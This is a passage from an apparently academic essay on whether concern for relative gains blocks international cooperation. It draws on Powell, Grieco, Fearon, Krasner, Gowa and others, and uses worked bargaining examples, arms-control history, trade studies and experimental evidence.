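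Miller concludes that the realists and institutionalists were disputing assumptions about what states want, which evidence could never settle. He is right that a refusal alone cannot settle the dispute, but the assumptions lead to different predictions when only the military situation changes. A state with a fixed k of 2 would refuse the opening deal even from behind an impregnable border, while the state in the illustration would sign it. An analyst could test the assumptions by comparing the same two rivals before and after a change in the cost of war between them.

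However, Grieco's k rises with the danger a partner poses, which is also roughly what the illustration implies. The two positions differ on states that cannot profitably fight each other, where Grieco's k stays above 0 but the concern in the illustration disappears.

### Grieco's reply

In a 1993 debate over the models, Grieco objected that they left out sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what scholars gain from making different assumptions about preferences and about constraints. They disagreed about whether the explanation belongs in preferences or in constraints as much as about what governments do.

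Grieco's evidence from the Tokyo Round shows why he wanted sources of concern about relative gains other than force. European Community officials in the 1980s did not fear an American invasion. If force were the only reason to mind a partner's gains, the Community's k should have been 0, and its resistance to stronger codes must have had another cause, such as farm lobbies or a wish for better terms. Grieco could instead argue that the resistance proves Powell's model incomplete. The Tokyo Round evidence is consistent with both readings.

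Powell's method also applies to economic threats. A country that gains a larger market can threaten to close it, and a country that controls a key component can threaten to withhold it. If the opening deal let B extract 3 units from A in later trade talks, A would end up with 9 and would refuse the deal, even if neither side had an army. The relevant cost would then be what B loses by carrying out its threat. This extension could explain why allies worry about relative gains without assuming that they dislike each other's prosperity. It also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any gain gives a partner some leverage.

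### Arms that work without a war

In the illustration, military strength matters only if B attacks. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon argued that arms also settle disputed issues short of war. China, for example, has used coastguard ships and water cannon to turn Philippine vessels away from reefs in the South China Sea without the two countries going to war.

In the standard model of bargaining under threat of war, as presented in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, two states divide something they both want. War would give it to A with probability p, at costs of cA to A and cB to B. Both states prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share lies in the bargaining range, between p − cA and p + cB.

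Suppose A and B dispute a stretch of sea worth 20 units, and each would lose 4 units, or 0.2 of the sea's value, by fighting over it, whoever wins. If they are equally likely to win, neither gains by fighting as long as A's share is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the opening deal cuts A's chance of winning to 0.3, that range falls to between 0.1 and 0.5. If the two sides settle in the middle of the range each time, A's part of the sea falls from 10 units to 6. A gains 2 units from the deal but loses 4 units of the sea, so it should refuse the deal.

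A loses 0.2 of whatever is in dispute however costly war is, as long as the cost is the same for both sides and they settle in the middle. A therefore refuses the deal if the thing in dispute is worth more than 10 units. In the first illustration, by contrast, A's concern disappeared once war became costly enough.

The two states need not settle in the middle of the range, however. With costs of 4, the two ranges overlap, and A could keep an equal share of the sea after the deal if it held out successfully. With costs of 1, the ranges are 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.25 to 0.35, so A must lose at least 2 units however well it bargains. Higher war costs therefore weaken the link between military strength and the terms of a settlement but do not remove it. A trade deal between states with no serious dispute is different, because there would be little for B's extra strength to influence.

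Fearon also argued that anarchy could not make a purely zero-sum world tragic. The tragedy in Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* is that states that only want to be safe end up in conflicts that leave them all worse off. This can happen only if there is another outcome they would all have preferred. If r were 1 for every pair of states, one state's loss would be the other's gain, so no outcome could be worse than another for both. A world government could change who won, but it could not make both sides better off.

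A realist who assumes that states care only about relative gains therefore cannot blame anarchy for their misfortune. Under Powell's approach, a realist can. In the first illustration, both states want the deal, both lose when A refuses it, and an authority able to punish B for attacking would make both better off. This should suit Waltz, who argued that states fear a partner's larger share because of what the partner might do with it.

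### When nobody knows the odds

The illustration gives A an exact figure for B's chance of victory, which no government has. In February 2022, many Western analysts expected Kyiv to fall to Russia within days, but it did not. More realistically, A would have an estimate, q, of the probability that B will attack after the deal. If war costs 2, A ends up with 12 units if it signs and B stays peaceful, 5.8 if it signs and B attacks, and 10 if it refuses. A should sign if q is below 2/6.2, about 32 per cent.

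If war costs 4, the same calculation puts the limit at 24 per cent. A higher cost of war makes A more cautious about any given risk of attack, but it should also make an attack less likely, so the overall effect depends on how well each side knows the other's costs. If A signs at a risk of 20 per cent, it will sometimes end up at war, and if it wrongly puts the risk at 50 per cent, it will refuse a partner that never intended to attack. A's behaviour depends on what it believes about the usability of force, so a researcher who measures only the real military balance may misjudge why a deal failed.

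The illustration leaves out the effect that refusing a deal has on security. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, pointed out that economic conflict can itself make a potential threat worse. If refusing harms relations enough to reduce A's payoff by 1 unit, A is choosing between 9 and the gamble, and with war costing 2 it should sign at any risk of attack below 48 per cent. Liberman thought that fears for security would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, for two further reasons. First, alliances among several great powers are too fluid for a state to gain much safety by trading less. Second, the countries most threatening to each other would probably gain little relative to each other from trade. The second reason fits the United States and the Soviet Union better than the United States and China, which trade goods worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Washington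 has since restricted sales of advanced chips to China on explicitly military grounds.

### Nuclear weapons

In the first illustration, even if B were certain to win, an attack would raise its holdings only from 14 to 26, so it would never attack if its losses from war exceeded 12. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed any possible gain. This reasoning underlies Mearsheimer's concession about states with secure nuclear forces.

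The Cold War fits Powell's argument only in part. By the 1970s, each superpower could have destroyed the other after absorbing an attack, yet the United States and its allies kept restricting exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc until 1994 through a committee known as CoCom. By his reasoning, if nuclear weapons had made force unusable, the restrictions would have given up profitable trade for nothing.

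One explanation is that some gains can change how much damage a state would suffer in a war. Better sensors might help a state find its rival's missile submarines, and better guidance might help it destroy missiles in their silos. A government might therefore worry a great deal about a rival's progress in electronics while ignoring its profits from wheat.

Another is that threats still work between states that dread war. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev reportedly told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, but the Americans would have to cross a frontier. Local military strength mattered in Berlin because it determined which side would have to take the first dangerous step. A government in such a standoff has reason to care who is getting stronger on the ground, even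 if neither side intends to fight.

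## Fearon's case: many such disputes are bargaining over terms

If A and B split the 6 units of the opening deal equally, B has no reason to attack. They may still fail to agree, possibly because of how they bargain, which is the subject of Fearon's 1998 article. Governments can nearly always write a treaty on arms, trade or pollution in many ways, and they disagree about which is best. They have to agree on a version before anyone can keep to it or cheat on it.

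Fearon thought a two-by-two matrix was a poor model of this first stage, because bargaining takes time. Each side makes offers or waits, and both can bluff because neither knows the least the other would accept.

### Waiting for better terms

Fearon modelled the bargain as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose something for as long as they wait and the first to give in loses the prize. Suppose the opening deal provides benefits every year instead of once, and comes in only two versions. One gives A 2 units a year and B 4, and the other gives A 4 and B 2. Neither gets anything until they agree.

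If A holds out for another year, it loses the 2 units it could have had on B's terms. If B gives way during that year, A gets 2 extra units every year from then on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year (a discount factor of about 0.9), those extra units are worth 2/0.1, or 20, today. A therefore does better by waiting if it thinks B is more than 10 per cent likely to give way within the year. B faces the same choice. In the model, a standoff continues only while each side's chance of conceding leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. If each concedes at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the standoff lasts five years on average.

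| Discount rate | Discount factor | Present value of the better terms | Yearly chance of concession at which waiting breaks even | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 10 | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 0.90 | 20 | 10% | 5 years |
| 5% | 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 10 years |

Institutionalists had wanted to lengthen the shadow of the future because patient states have less reason to cheat. The states in the bottom row would find an agreement easiest to keep, but they take four times as long to reach one as the states in the top row. Even so, waiting destroys on average a third of what the agreement would have been worth to the two governments in every row, because governments that discount the future less wait longer but lose less from any given delay.

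Disputes end sooner when the lack of agreement does more harm to both sides. If it also took 3 units a year from each side, say through spending on extra weapons, the average standoff at a 10 per cent discount rate would last two years instead of five. In Fearon's own example, even the worse terms are 5 units a year better than no agreement, and the better terms add only 1 more. In that case the two states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even if they bargain as wastefully as the model allows.

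These calculations assume that each government knows how much the other loses from delay. Fearon also solved a version in which it doesn't. In that version, the state that loses least without a deal holds out longest, and by holding out it proves that its losses are small. As before, a longer future means a longer delay.

The weakest assumption is that there are only two versions of the deal. If A and B could also choose 3 units each, and each knew the other's costs, they would agree at once in standard bargaining models. Fearon conceded that when governments can split the difference but don't know each other's limits, it is theoretically unclear whether a long future causes delay.

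An equal split is also easier to enforce, because a state with a small share has less to lose by cheating. Suppose cheating on the yearly deal brings 5 units in the first year and nothing after that. Under the trigger strategy, a state that receives 2 units a year needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep its word, while one that receives 3 needs only 0.4. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.5 could sustain the equal split but not the 3–2 split that favours B. B might therefore avoid the unequal deal even if it cared nothing about relative gains.

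Trade talks often look like a war of attrition. In the Kennedy Round of GATT negotiations, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. Governments also seem to take longer to reach agreements that would last a long time. Russia and Japan have argued over the southern Kuril islands since 1945, while governments usually agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency. Fearon offered only broad comparisons of this kind because he saw no good way to measure a government's discount rate.

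He also warned that studies of negotiations understate the importance of cheating. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they couldn't enforce, so fear of cheating may have done the most harm in cases that never reached negotiations.

### When relative gains block every deal

Fearon accepted that relative gains can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides, but only when the states cannot commit themselves not to exploit a later advantage and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power.

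The illustration based on Powell's argument meets the condition about commitment, because B cannot bind itself not to attack, but it does not meet the condition about division. Suppose war costs each side 3 units and each unit of lead adds 0.1 to the leader's chance of winning, so that a lead of 2 gives the 0.7 used earlier. B then gains by attacking only if its lead is above about 1.4 units. A can therefore safely sign any split that gives it at least 2.3 units and B no more than 3.7. The original terms of 2 and 4 are just outside that range, and B gets nothing if it insists on them.

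The same puzzle arises if A simply dislikes B's gains, as in Grieco's formula, because A would still accept an equal split at any r below 1.

Snidal had pointed out in 1991 that states could adjust the terms of an agreement. Grieco replied in 1993 that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible that they would remove the concern about unequal gains through bargaining "as a matter of course". Fearon thought this a bare assertion. Unequal gains in signed agreements are poor evidence that governments refuse such gains, because some governments accepted them. Grieco was right that balancing the gains can be difficult, as Norway's long reluctance to join its neighbours showed, but he still had to explain why it is difficult.

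B may not believe A. A would complain about B's larger share whether it feared an attack or only wanted better terms, so B may hold out for 4 units in the hope that A is bluffing. For this reason Fearon suggested that a relative-gains problem may prevent cooperation only when there is also a bargaining problem. A's fear rules out some terms, and the dispute over the remaining ones stops the deal.

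The gains may also be hard to divide. If B's 4 units come as technical knowledge, B cannot give one back. It could pay A in money instead, but if the payment is due after B has pulled ahead, A has to trust B again. Fearon described a severe form of this trust problem in civil wars. A faction that takes control of the government can use it to crush the others, so a promise to share power later may be worthless.

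Uncertainty can make every division unattractive. Suppose A and B each have 10 units, and a deal will give 5 more to one and 1 more to the other, with an equal chance of either result. Each side expects to gain 3. If war costs each side 2 units, the side that gets 5 will attack, because its chance of winning is now 0.9. It will end with 21.4 units on average and the other side with 0.6. Before signing, each side can therefore expect 11 units, which is more than it has now. A government that looked only at the average would sign, but one that was averse to risk might well refuse. Tilting the expected split towards A would only make the gamble worse for B. Fearon raised risk aversion as a possible explanation and noted that scholars of relative gains had not developed it.

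Fearon's conditions also imply that evidence of a concern for relative gains should show that leaders feared military threats or economic extortion. He found little sign of either fear in two studies of hard bargaining, Grieco's on the United States and the European Community and Michael Mastanduno's on American policy towards Japanese industry. Mastanduno had written that the immediate concern was economic well-being rather than military security. In an industry where early sales reduce later costs, a government may worry about a rival's lead because it expects its own firms to earn less, which is a concern about absolute gains. Grieco need not accept Fearon's standard, since he thought that governments had other reasons to mind a partner's gains.

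### Krasner and the Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements where neither side can be made better off without making the other worse off. In the opening deal, every split of the full 6 units lies on it, because anything more for A has to come from B. In his 1991 article on global communications, subtitled "Life on the Pareto Frontier", Krasner argued that governments in this field mostly agreed on what they wanted to avoid and fought over which point on the frontier to choose.

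His four cases were broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). In broadcasting and remote sensing, power was very unequal and governments disagreed about basic principles. No international regime developed, and stronger states did as they pleased. A country that could send a signal or a satellite over a border had little need for the other country's consent.

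Governments created rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, which no country could manage alone. Transmitters in two neighbouring countries interfere with each other if they use the same frequency, so both countries want an agreed allocation. Until the 1970s, the choice among allocations caused little conflict. New technologies then changed states' interests and power, and disputes over distribution intensified. Krasner found that relative bargaining power mostly determined who won.

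The technical standards described earlier show how power can decide the terms even if neither side minds the other's gains (r = 0). Agreement on standard 1 gives A 4 units and B 2, agreement on standard 2 gives A 2 and B 4, and no agreement gives both nothing. Now suppose A's home market is so large that A can earn 3 units by using standard 1 alone. A would then never accept standard 2, and B does best to adopt standard 1.

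Krasner presented his findings as a criticism of theories that explained institutions as remedies for poor information. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, thought the article disputed the emphasis of those theories, not their logic. He pointed out that Krasner had admitted the two approaches were logically consistent, and suggested calling Krasner's position "distributionally sensitive institutionalism". This reading seems fair. Institutions were still necessary in Krasner's cases, because all parties would have been worse off without an agreed allocation. His argument does not depend on governments refusing profitable deals because a rival would profit more.

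### The arms talks of the 1950s and SALT I

Arms control is a harder test, since a rival's advantage there is plainly military. On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union proposed a plan to reduce armed forces and prohibit atomic weapons. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) argues that the two sides were by then close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) described the months that followed as a Soviet initiative met by an American "reservation".

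Evangelista worked from declassified American documents, including a memorandum by the Secretary of Defense that the government released in full only in 1989, at his request. He concluded that Washington did not want a treaty at the time. Most officials preferred the risks of an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow, so the game was a deadlock. He attributed much of this to politics within the American government, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had an institutional interest in building up their forces.

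Fearon accepted that the United States was not bargaining seriously over arms in the 1950s, but he saw the talks as part of a longer contest. In a memorandum of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that its greater potential gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles considered the arms race expensive, but he expected Moscow to tire of it first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the wait.

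A realist could also cite this memorandum as evidence. Dulles saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union go on paying for a race that it could less easily afford, much as a state with a high r values its rival's losses. He was bargaining if he would have signed a treaty that preserved the American lead, but if he would have refused even that, Evangelista's reading is the better one.

The two accounts also differ over whose preferences counted. Evangelista thought the Joint Chiefs did not regard the race as costly and could block concessions. Fearon replied that they had no formal veto over the president, though they could testify against him in Congress. If Eisenhower could not have overruled them, their opposition might have prevented a treaty regardless of what Dulles expected to gain by waiting.

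Fear of cheating played a part too. Moscow refused inspections on its soil because it expected the inspectors to spy. When the diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Khrushchev told him that nobody could keep a mouse in the room away from the cheese. At Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each country photograph the other's territory from the air. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats the proposal as a failed attempt at cooperation, but by Fearon's account, Dulles supported it mainly to deflect pressure for arms control from allies and the public while the United States continued a race in which it was doing well.

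The two governments continued to discuss terms. In an informal 1957 memorandum, published by the U.S. State Department, the American delegation recognised "a certain validity" in the Soviet point that the Soviet Union had much more territory and long frontiers. This looks like bargaining, though a government can bargain without intending to sign an agreement.

The two sides reached agreements where each could see what the other was doing. CNA counts the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 as a partial success that later failed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 needed no inspectors, because either government could detect a test in the atmosphere and resume its own testing. Talks on a ban that would also have covered underground tests had by then lasted six years and stalled over how many inspections Moscow would allow and how inspectors would carry them out.

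By the time of SALT I, the strategic arms talks that ended in 1972, satellites had solved much of the problem of verification. The American and Soviet governments spent their time arguing over how many anti-missile systems each could have and where it could put them, and above all over which missiles would count and in what relative numbers. Fearon took this as support for his model, since two states that expected to deal with each other for a long time and could monitor each other well were still contesting who would back down.

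The talks also show that a government can want an edge over its rival and still sign a treaty with it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the part of SALT I that limited defences against missiles. A government that cared only about advantage would have had no treaty to offer that Moscow would accept.

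### Telling the two apart

A bargainer holds out and then signs. A state with a true relative-gains problem prefers no deal on any of the available terms. An analyst can tell them apart by watching what happens when the circumstances change:

| What changes | State bargaining over terms | State with a relative-gains problem |
|---|---|---|
| The partner offers a larger share | Signs, or asks for still more | Refuses every share that the partner is able to offer |
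| A deadline approaches | Often concedes just before it | Lets it pass |
| The partner can no longer exploit a lead | Goes on disputing the terms | Signs terms that it had refused |

The last row is the most useful because it separates the two motives even when the terms stay the same. It also shows why a late signature is weak evidence by itself. Between 1955 and 1972 the Soviet Union closed much of the gap with the American missile force, so an arms race offered Washington less than it had under Dulles. The United States may have been holding out for better terms all along, or it may have wanted no agreement in 1955 and changed its mind as its lead shrank.

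In the attrition example with a 5 per cent discount rate, the two states have about a 37 per cent chance of still having no deal after ten years, even though each would accept the other's terms rather than never reach an agreement. Someone who studied only that decade could easily mistake them for states that wanted no deal.

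## Does an advantage gained through cooperation accumulate?

Suppose A and B sign on the original terms, and B moves 2 units ahead. How much this hurts A depends on what happens to the lead afterwards. After ten rounds, the lead will be 5.2 units if it grows by 10 per cent a round, 2,048 units if it doubles every round, and 0.7 units if it shrinks by 10 per cent a round.

Suppose A keeps its own 2 units and applies Grieco's formula to the gap it expects after ten rounds. It refuses if k is above 2 divided by that gap:

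| What happens to the gap each round | Gap after ten rounds | A refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Stays the same | 2 | 1 |
| Grows by 10% | 5.2 | 0.39 |
| Doubles | 2,048 | 0.001 |

Two governments that equally dislike being behind can therefore disagree about the same deal because they have different expectations of how the lead will change. Few leads double ten times in a row, since markets fill up and rivals copy one another, but a government that expected a lead to keep doubling would refuse almost any unequal deal.

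As with repeating the opening deal, growth changes A's decision only if the gap grows faster than A's own gains. If both states' gains grow by 10 per cent a round, the gap is again 5.2, but A still refuses only if k is above 1.

A growing lead can also threaten a state that doesn't mind being behind. In the illustration based on Powell's argument, a lead of 2 units gives B a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and B stays at peace if war costs it 5 units. Suppose each further unit adds 10 percentage points to B's chance while A's wealth stays at 12. B then gains by attacking once the lead passes about 2.3 units, which takes two rounds if the lead grows by 10 per cent a round. Even one of Keohane's rational egoists in A's position would refuse the deal if it foresaw this, although the lead is harmless when the deal is signed.

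### Gains that help to win more gains

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that a state has good reason to worry about a partner's larger gain if the advantage accumulates, helping the partner do better in later rounds, and much less reason if each round starts afresh. Analysts can therefore look for evidence that gains accumulate, instead of relying only on a state's refusal to cooperate. Matthews also partly answers Miller's complaint, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, that realists were unclear about why absolute gains must always turn into relative ones later.

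An advantage in making computer chips seems likely to accumulate. Manufacturers waste fewer chips as they gain experience, so the firm that sells most can cut its prices and sell even more. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated that a memory-chip maker's costs fell by about 20 per cent each time its cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a firm that has made twice as many chips as a rival has costs about 20 per cent lower.

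But Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learned about a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own, and as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Allowing for this roughly halves the cost advantage in the example, to about 10 per cent. Experience with one generation of chips also helped little with the next. A lead in memory chips could therefore matter a great deal for a few years and then mostly disappear. A lead in AI could last longer if, as some claim, AI systems speed up AI research.

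Gains in territory may last longer. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that repeatedly divide territory, with each division determining their odds of winning a war in the next period. In a version of the earlier example, the disputed sea is worth 20 units, of which B holds 12 and A holds 8. Every year the two sides divide it again in proportion to their chances of winning a war.

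If each unit that B holds above 10 adds 6 percentage points to its chance of winning, B's 2 extra units become 2.4 after a year and 2.9 after two, and B holds the whole sea within nine years. If each unit adds only 4 points, the 2 extra units shrink to 0.2 in ten years. The lead grows if each unit adds more than 5 points and shrinks if it adds less, and a government would struggle to estimate the effect of a reef or an airstrip that precisely.

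A never has to fight in this example. Each settlement gives it more than a war would that year, so it can lose everything through concessions that each look sensible. The example assumes that neither government looks beyond the current year. A government that saw where the concessions were leading might prefer to fight early, while its chances were still good.

### Trade that pays for arms

Ordinary income can matter too, if the partner spends some of it on weapons. Gowa developed this argument in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989). Trade lets a country produce more with the same workers and factories, which frees some of them for military use. The effect on other countries' safety is a security externality, because the traders do not bear it. A company that exports machine tools counts its profit but not the extra tanks the buyer's country can now afford. Companies left to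 themselves will therefore trade too much with their country's adversaries and too little with its allies.

Gowa expected governments to correct this mainly in a bipolar world, where there are two great powers and an ally has no better side to join. Among several great powers an ally can switch, as Italy did in 1915 when it went to war against Austria-Hungary, its ally of more than thirty years. Suppose an ally spends 0.4 units of its gains from trade on arms. A gains 0.4 if the ally stays loyal and loses 0.4 if it changes sides. If A puts the chance of a switch at 5 per cent, the arms are worth 0.36 to it on average. If the chance is 40 per cent, they are worth only 0.08.

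Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993) tested the argument in *Power Politics and International Trade*, using eighty years of trade between major powers, beginning in 1905. They found that allies traded more than the size of their economies and populations and the distance between them would predict. The effect was large and statistically significant, and it was stronger in the bipolar period than when there were several great powers.

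The difference between periods is the weaker part of this evidence, because it rests on a single bipolar era. After 1945, America's main allies were market economies that belonged to GATT, while the Soviet Union planned its trade centrally. America and its allies might have traded heavily with each other and lightly with Moscow even without security concerns. In *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares (1998) studied the major powers again and found that pairs of democracies and states with similar interests traded more, but found no comparable effect of alliances.

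Gowa's argument is compatible with Snidal's, although she thought that additional great powers discourage trade between allies and he thought that additional states make cooperation easier. When there are several great powers, a government gains less security from enriching an ally and also less from impoverishing a rival, so security should have less effect on its choice of trading partners.

### Can A simply buy arms too?

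Morrow had already raised a different objection in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997). If B spends some of its gains on arms, A can spend some of its own to cancel the advantage. In the opening deal, B gains 4 units and A gains 2. If B spends a tenth of its gain on arms, A can match this with 0.4 units and keep 1.6. Matching would use up A's whole gain only if B spent half of its own.

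Morrow's argument gives a concrete meaning to r, the weight on a rival's payoff. If A has to match B's extra arms unit for unit, the deal is worth A's own gain minus the part of B's gain that B spends on arms, so r is the fraction of B's gain that goes to arms. Most governments spend less than 5 per cent of national income on their armed forces. With an r of 0.05, A would refuse a deal only if B gained more than 20 times as much as A did. Western analysts usually thought that the Soviet Union spent well over a tenth of its income on arms, but even with an r of 0.15, A would accept a deal in which B gained six times as much.

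The weight r is larger if countering arms costs more than buying them. If A needs 3 units to offset each unit that B spends, r rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Some goods also improve weapons directly, which is why governments restrict their export, and A may be unable to counter those weapons at any price. As in the earlier illustration, A must also see B's arms in time to respond.

Countries have traded heavily with their rivals. Liberman examined Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second. In 1913, after years of competition to build battleships, Britain was still Germany's largest customer. American companies supplied most of Japan's oil until Washington froze Japanese assets in July 1941, four years into Japan's war with China.

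A realist could reply that these governments simply made a mistake, since Japan did use American oil to fight. That reply is less convincing because stopping the trade helped to persuade Japan's leaders to attack that December. Without American oil, their navy would have run short of fuel. Liberman's warning that economic conflict can make a threat worse fits this case well. The British case is more ambiguous. Britain might have worried about German gains but tolerated the trade because Germany could have sold many of the same goods elsewhere.

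### Experiments in which power wins more power

Trade statistics cannot isolate the effect of accumulation, because nobody can vary how much a country's lead helps it get further ahead while holding everything else constant. Economists can do this in a laboratory. *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, designed with political parties in mind, but its structure also suits rival states. The 288 participants, recruited at Purdue University, played in groups of three, either as individuals or as pairs making joint decisions.

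In each round, three players could each take a safe 60 points or join a common project. When the players had equal power, joining earned a player 110 points if all three joined, 50 if one other player did and 40 if nobody else did, so the game was a stag hunt. The players who joined divided the proceeds in proportion to their power. Everyone could then spend points to win power for the next round. After each round there was a seven in eight chance of another, so the game lasted eight rounds on average.

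In one version of the experiment, a player's power in the next round was its share of all the points spent. In the other, the computer first multiplied each player's spending by the power it already had, which the experimenters called an incumbency advantage. Suppose one player always outspends each of the others by 10 per cent. Without the incumbency advantage, that player has 35 per cent of the power after every round. With the advantage, its share grows from 35 per cent after one round to 56 per cent after ten. By then each of the other two earns only about 86 points when all three join. That is still more than 60, but it makes joining less worth the risk that another player stays out.

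Individuals joined the project in 51 per cent of rounds without the incumbency advantage and in 33 per cent with it. The gap was already there in the first round of a match, when 85 per cent joined without the advantage and 62 per cent with it. Everyone has equal power in that round and joining pays the same in both versions, so the players who held back were probably thinking about what would happen to them in later rounds, perhaps because they had seen it in earlier matches.

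This effect does not require anyone to care about relative gains. In the experimenters' predictive model, players consider only their own earnings, yet cooperation among all three becomes unstable when the incumbency advantage is strong. The experimenters also simulated players who disliked earning less than others. Their measure of envy averages the amounts by which others are ahead and, like the purely defensive version of Grieco's formula, ignores any lead the player has. The incumbency advantage reduced cooperation whether or not the simulated players were envious. Envy helped explain why real pairs cooperated less than individuals without an incumbency advantage, since the simulation reproduced that difference only with envious players.

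Competition for power reduced cooperation even without an incumbency advantage. *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment with 388 people, compared players who chose how much to spend on power with players who had to spend exactly 10 per cent of their earnings on it. Players who could choose cooperated much less. People were also less likely to join when power was unequal, and more likely to join when they had more power themselves.

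Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt*, kept the incumbency advantage but tested limits on what players could spend on power. Without a limit, players cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds overall and in only 15 per cent from the eighth round onwards. With a low limit, the figures were 73 and 60 per cent. When players could choose a limit themselves, most learned to agree on a low one.

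The results are encouraging for arms control, but states face problems that these players did not. A player could not hide its spending, destroy another player or look for a different partner, and participants in the 288-person experiment earned about $24 on average. People clearly cooperate less when power accumulates, but the experimenters wrote the accumulation into the rules, so the results don't show whether a lead in trade or technology accumulates between real states.

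### Trade that raises the cost of war

Trade can strengthen a partner and also give it more to lose from fighting. Mathias Thoenig (2023), in *Trade in the Shadow of War*, studied governments that bargain under the threat of a war that would disrupt their trade. The illustration based on Powell's argument can include the loss of trade. With a lead of 2 units, B attacks if its losses from war would be less than 4.2 units. In this example, B would lose 4 units from the fighting. If war also cut B off from goods that it can buy only from A, and it lost another 1 unit as a result, its total loss would be 5 and it would stay at peace. If B could buy the goods elsewhere and lost only another 0.1, its total loss would be 4.1 and it would attack.

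B's lead is the same in both cases, so a government that looks only at the gap in gains will misjudge the danger. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Thoenig reported in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade more with each other, and more likely if they trade more with everyone else.

Dependence on a partner can also accumulate, which gives the partner power without military force. A payments network, for example, becomes more useful as more countries join it, which also makes it harder to leave. The country that controls the network can then demand concessions by threatening to exclude others. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger examine this kind of power and estimate that the United States draws it from financial services and China from manufacturing.

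They also found that such power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of an entire supply. If a country that makes half of the world's output of a component stops exporting it, the other producers have to double their output to replace it. If it makes 90 per cent, they have to increase theirs tenfold, and if it makes 95 per cent, twentyfold. Gaining another 5 percentage points of the market therefore matters far more to customers when the country already has 90 per cent than when it has half.

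This is a reason to worry about a partner's gains in a few industries, not in trade as a whole. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger concluded that countries could get much of the security they want, with little overall loss of trade, by finding other suppliers for the key inputs that a dominant power now controls. They expect that if each country instead tries to reduce its dependence without coordinating, the world economy will break up more than is good for any of them.

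## How much do people and governments care about relative gains?

Whether a state refuses an unequal deal depends on r, the weight it puts on its rival's payoff, but the theorists never measured r. Political scientists have come closest with survey experiments, which ask ordinary people about invented trade deals. The researchers randomly assign respondents to groups that read slightly different descriptions of a deal. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the description.

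An experiment can estimate r if it gives both sides' gains as numbers and varies them both, but few have done so. Suppose 60 per cent of people support a deal that gives their country and its rival 2 units each. Support falls to 52 per cent if the rival gets 4 units instead, and rises to 62 per cent if the rival gets 4 and their own country gets 3. Each extra unit for the rival lowers support by 4 percentage points and each extra unit for their own country raises it by 10, so r is 4/10, or 0.4.

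Researchers also have to work out why people object to a partner's gain. Someone attached only to their own country wants it to prosper and ignores what foreigners get, as Keohane's egoists do, so their r is 0. Someone who dislikes inequality objects to a gap in either direction. Someone who fears a rival's power objects to its gains and should welcome its losses. These motives predict different answers:

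| Motive | If the partner gains more than one's own country | If one's own country gains and the partner is harmed more | Does it matter who the partner is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to one's own country | No effect | No effect | No |
| Dislike of inequality | Less support | Less support | No |
| Fear of a rival's power | Less support | More support | Yes |

### When only the partner's result changes

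Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked a random sample of Americans about trade and their general outlook in October 2013. The research company GfK recruited the sample. Two months later, 2,350 of these people read about a specific trade policy. In some versions Americans gained jobs and people in the partner country lost them, in others the reverse happened, and in others both countries gained. The number of jobs also varied.

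Respondents rated the policy on a four-point scale. When Americans gained jobs, average support was almost the same whether the partner gained (2.78) or lost (2.74). By this measure, the average American was indifferent to the partner's gain or loss.

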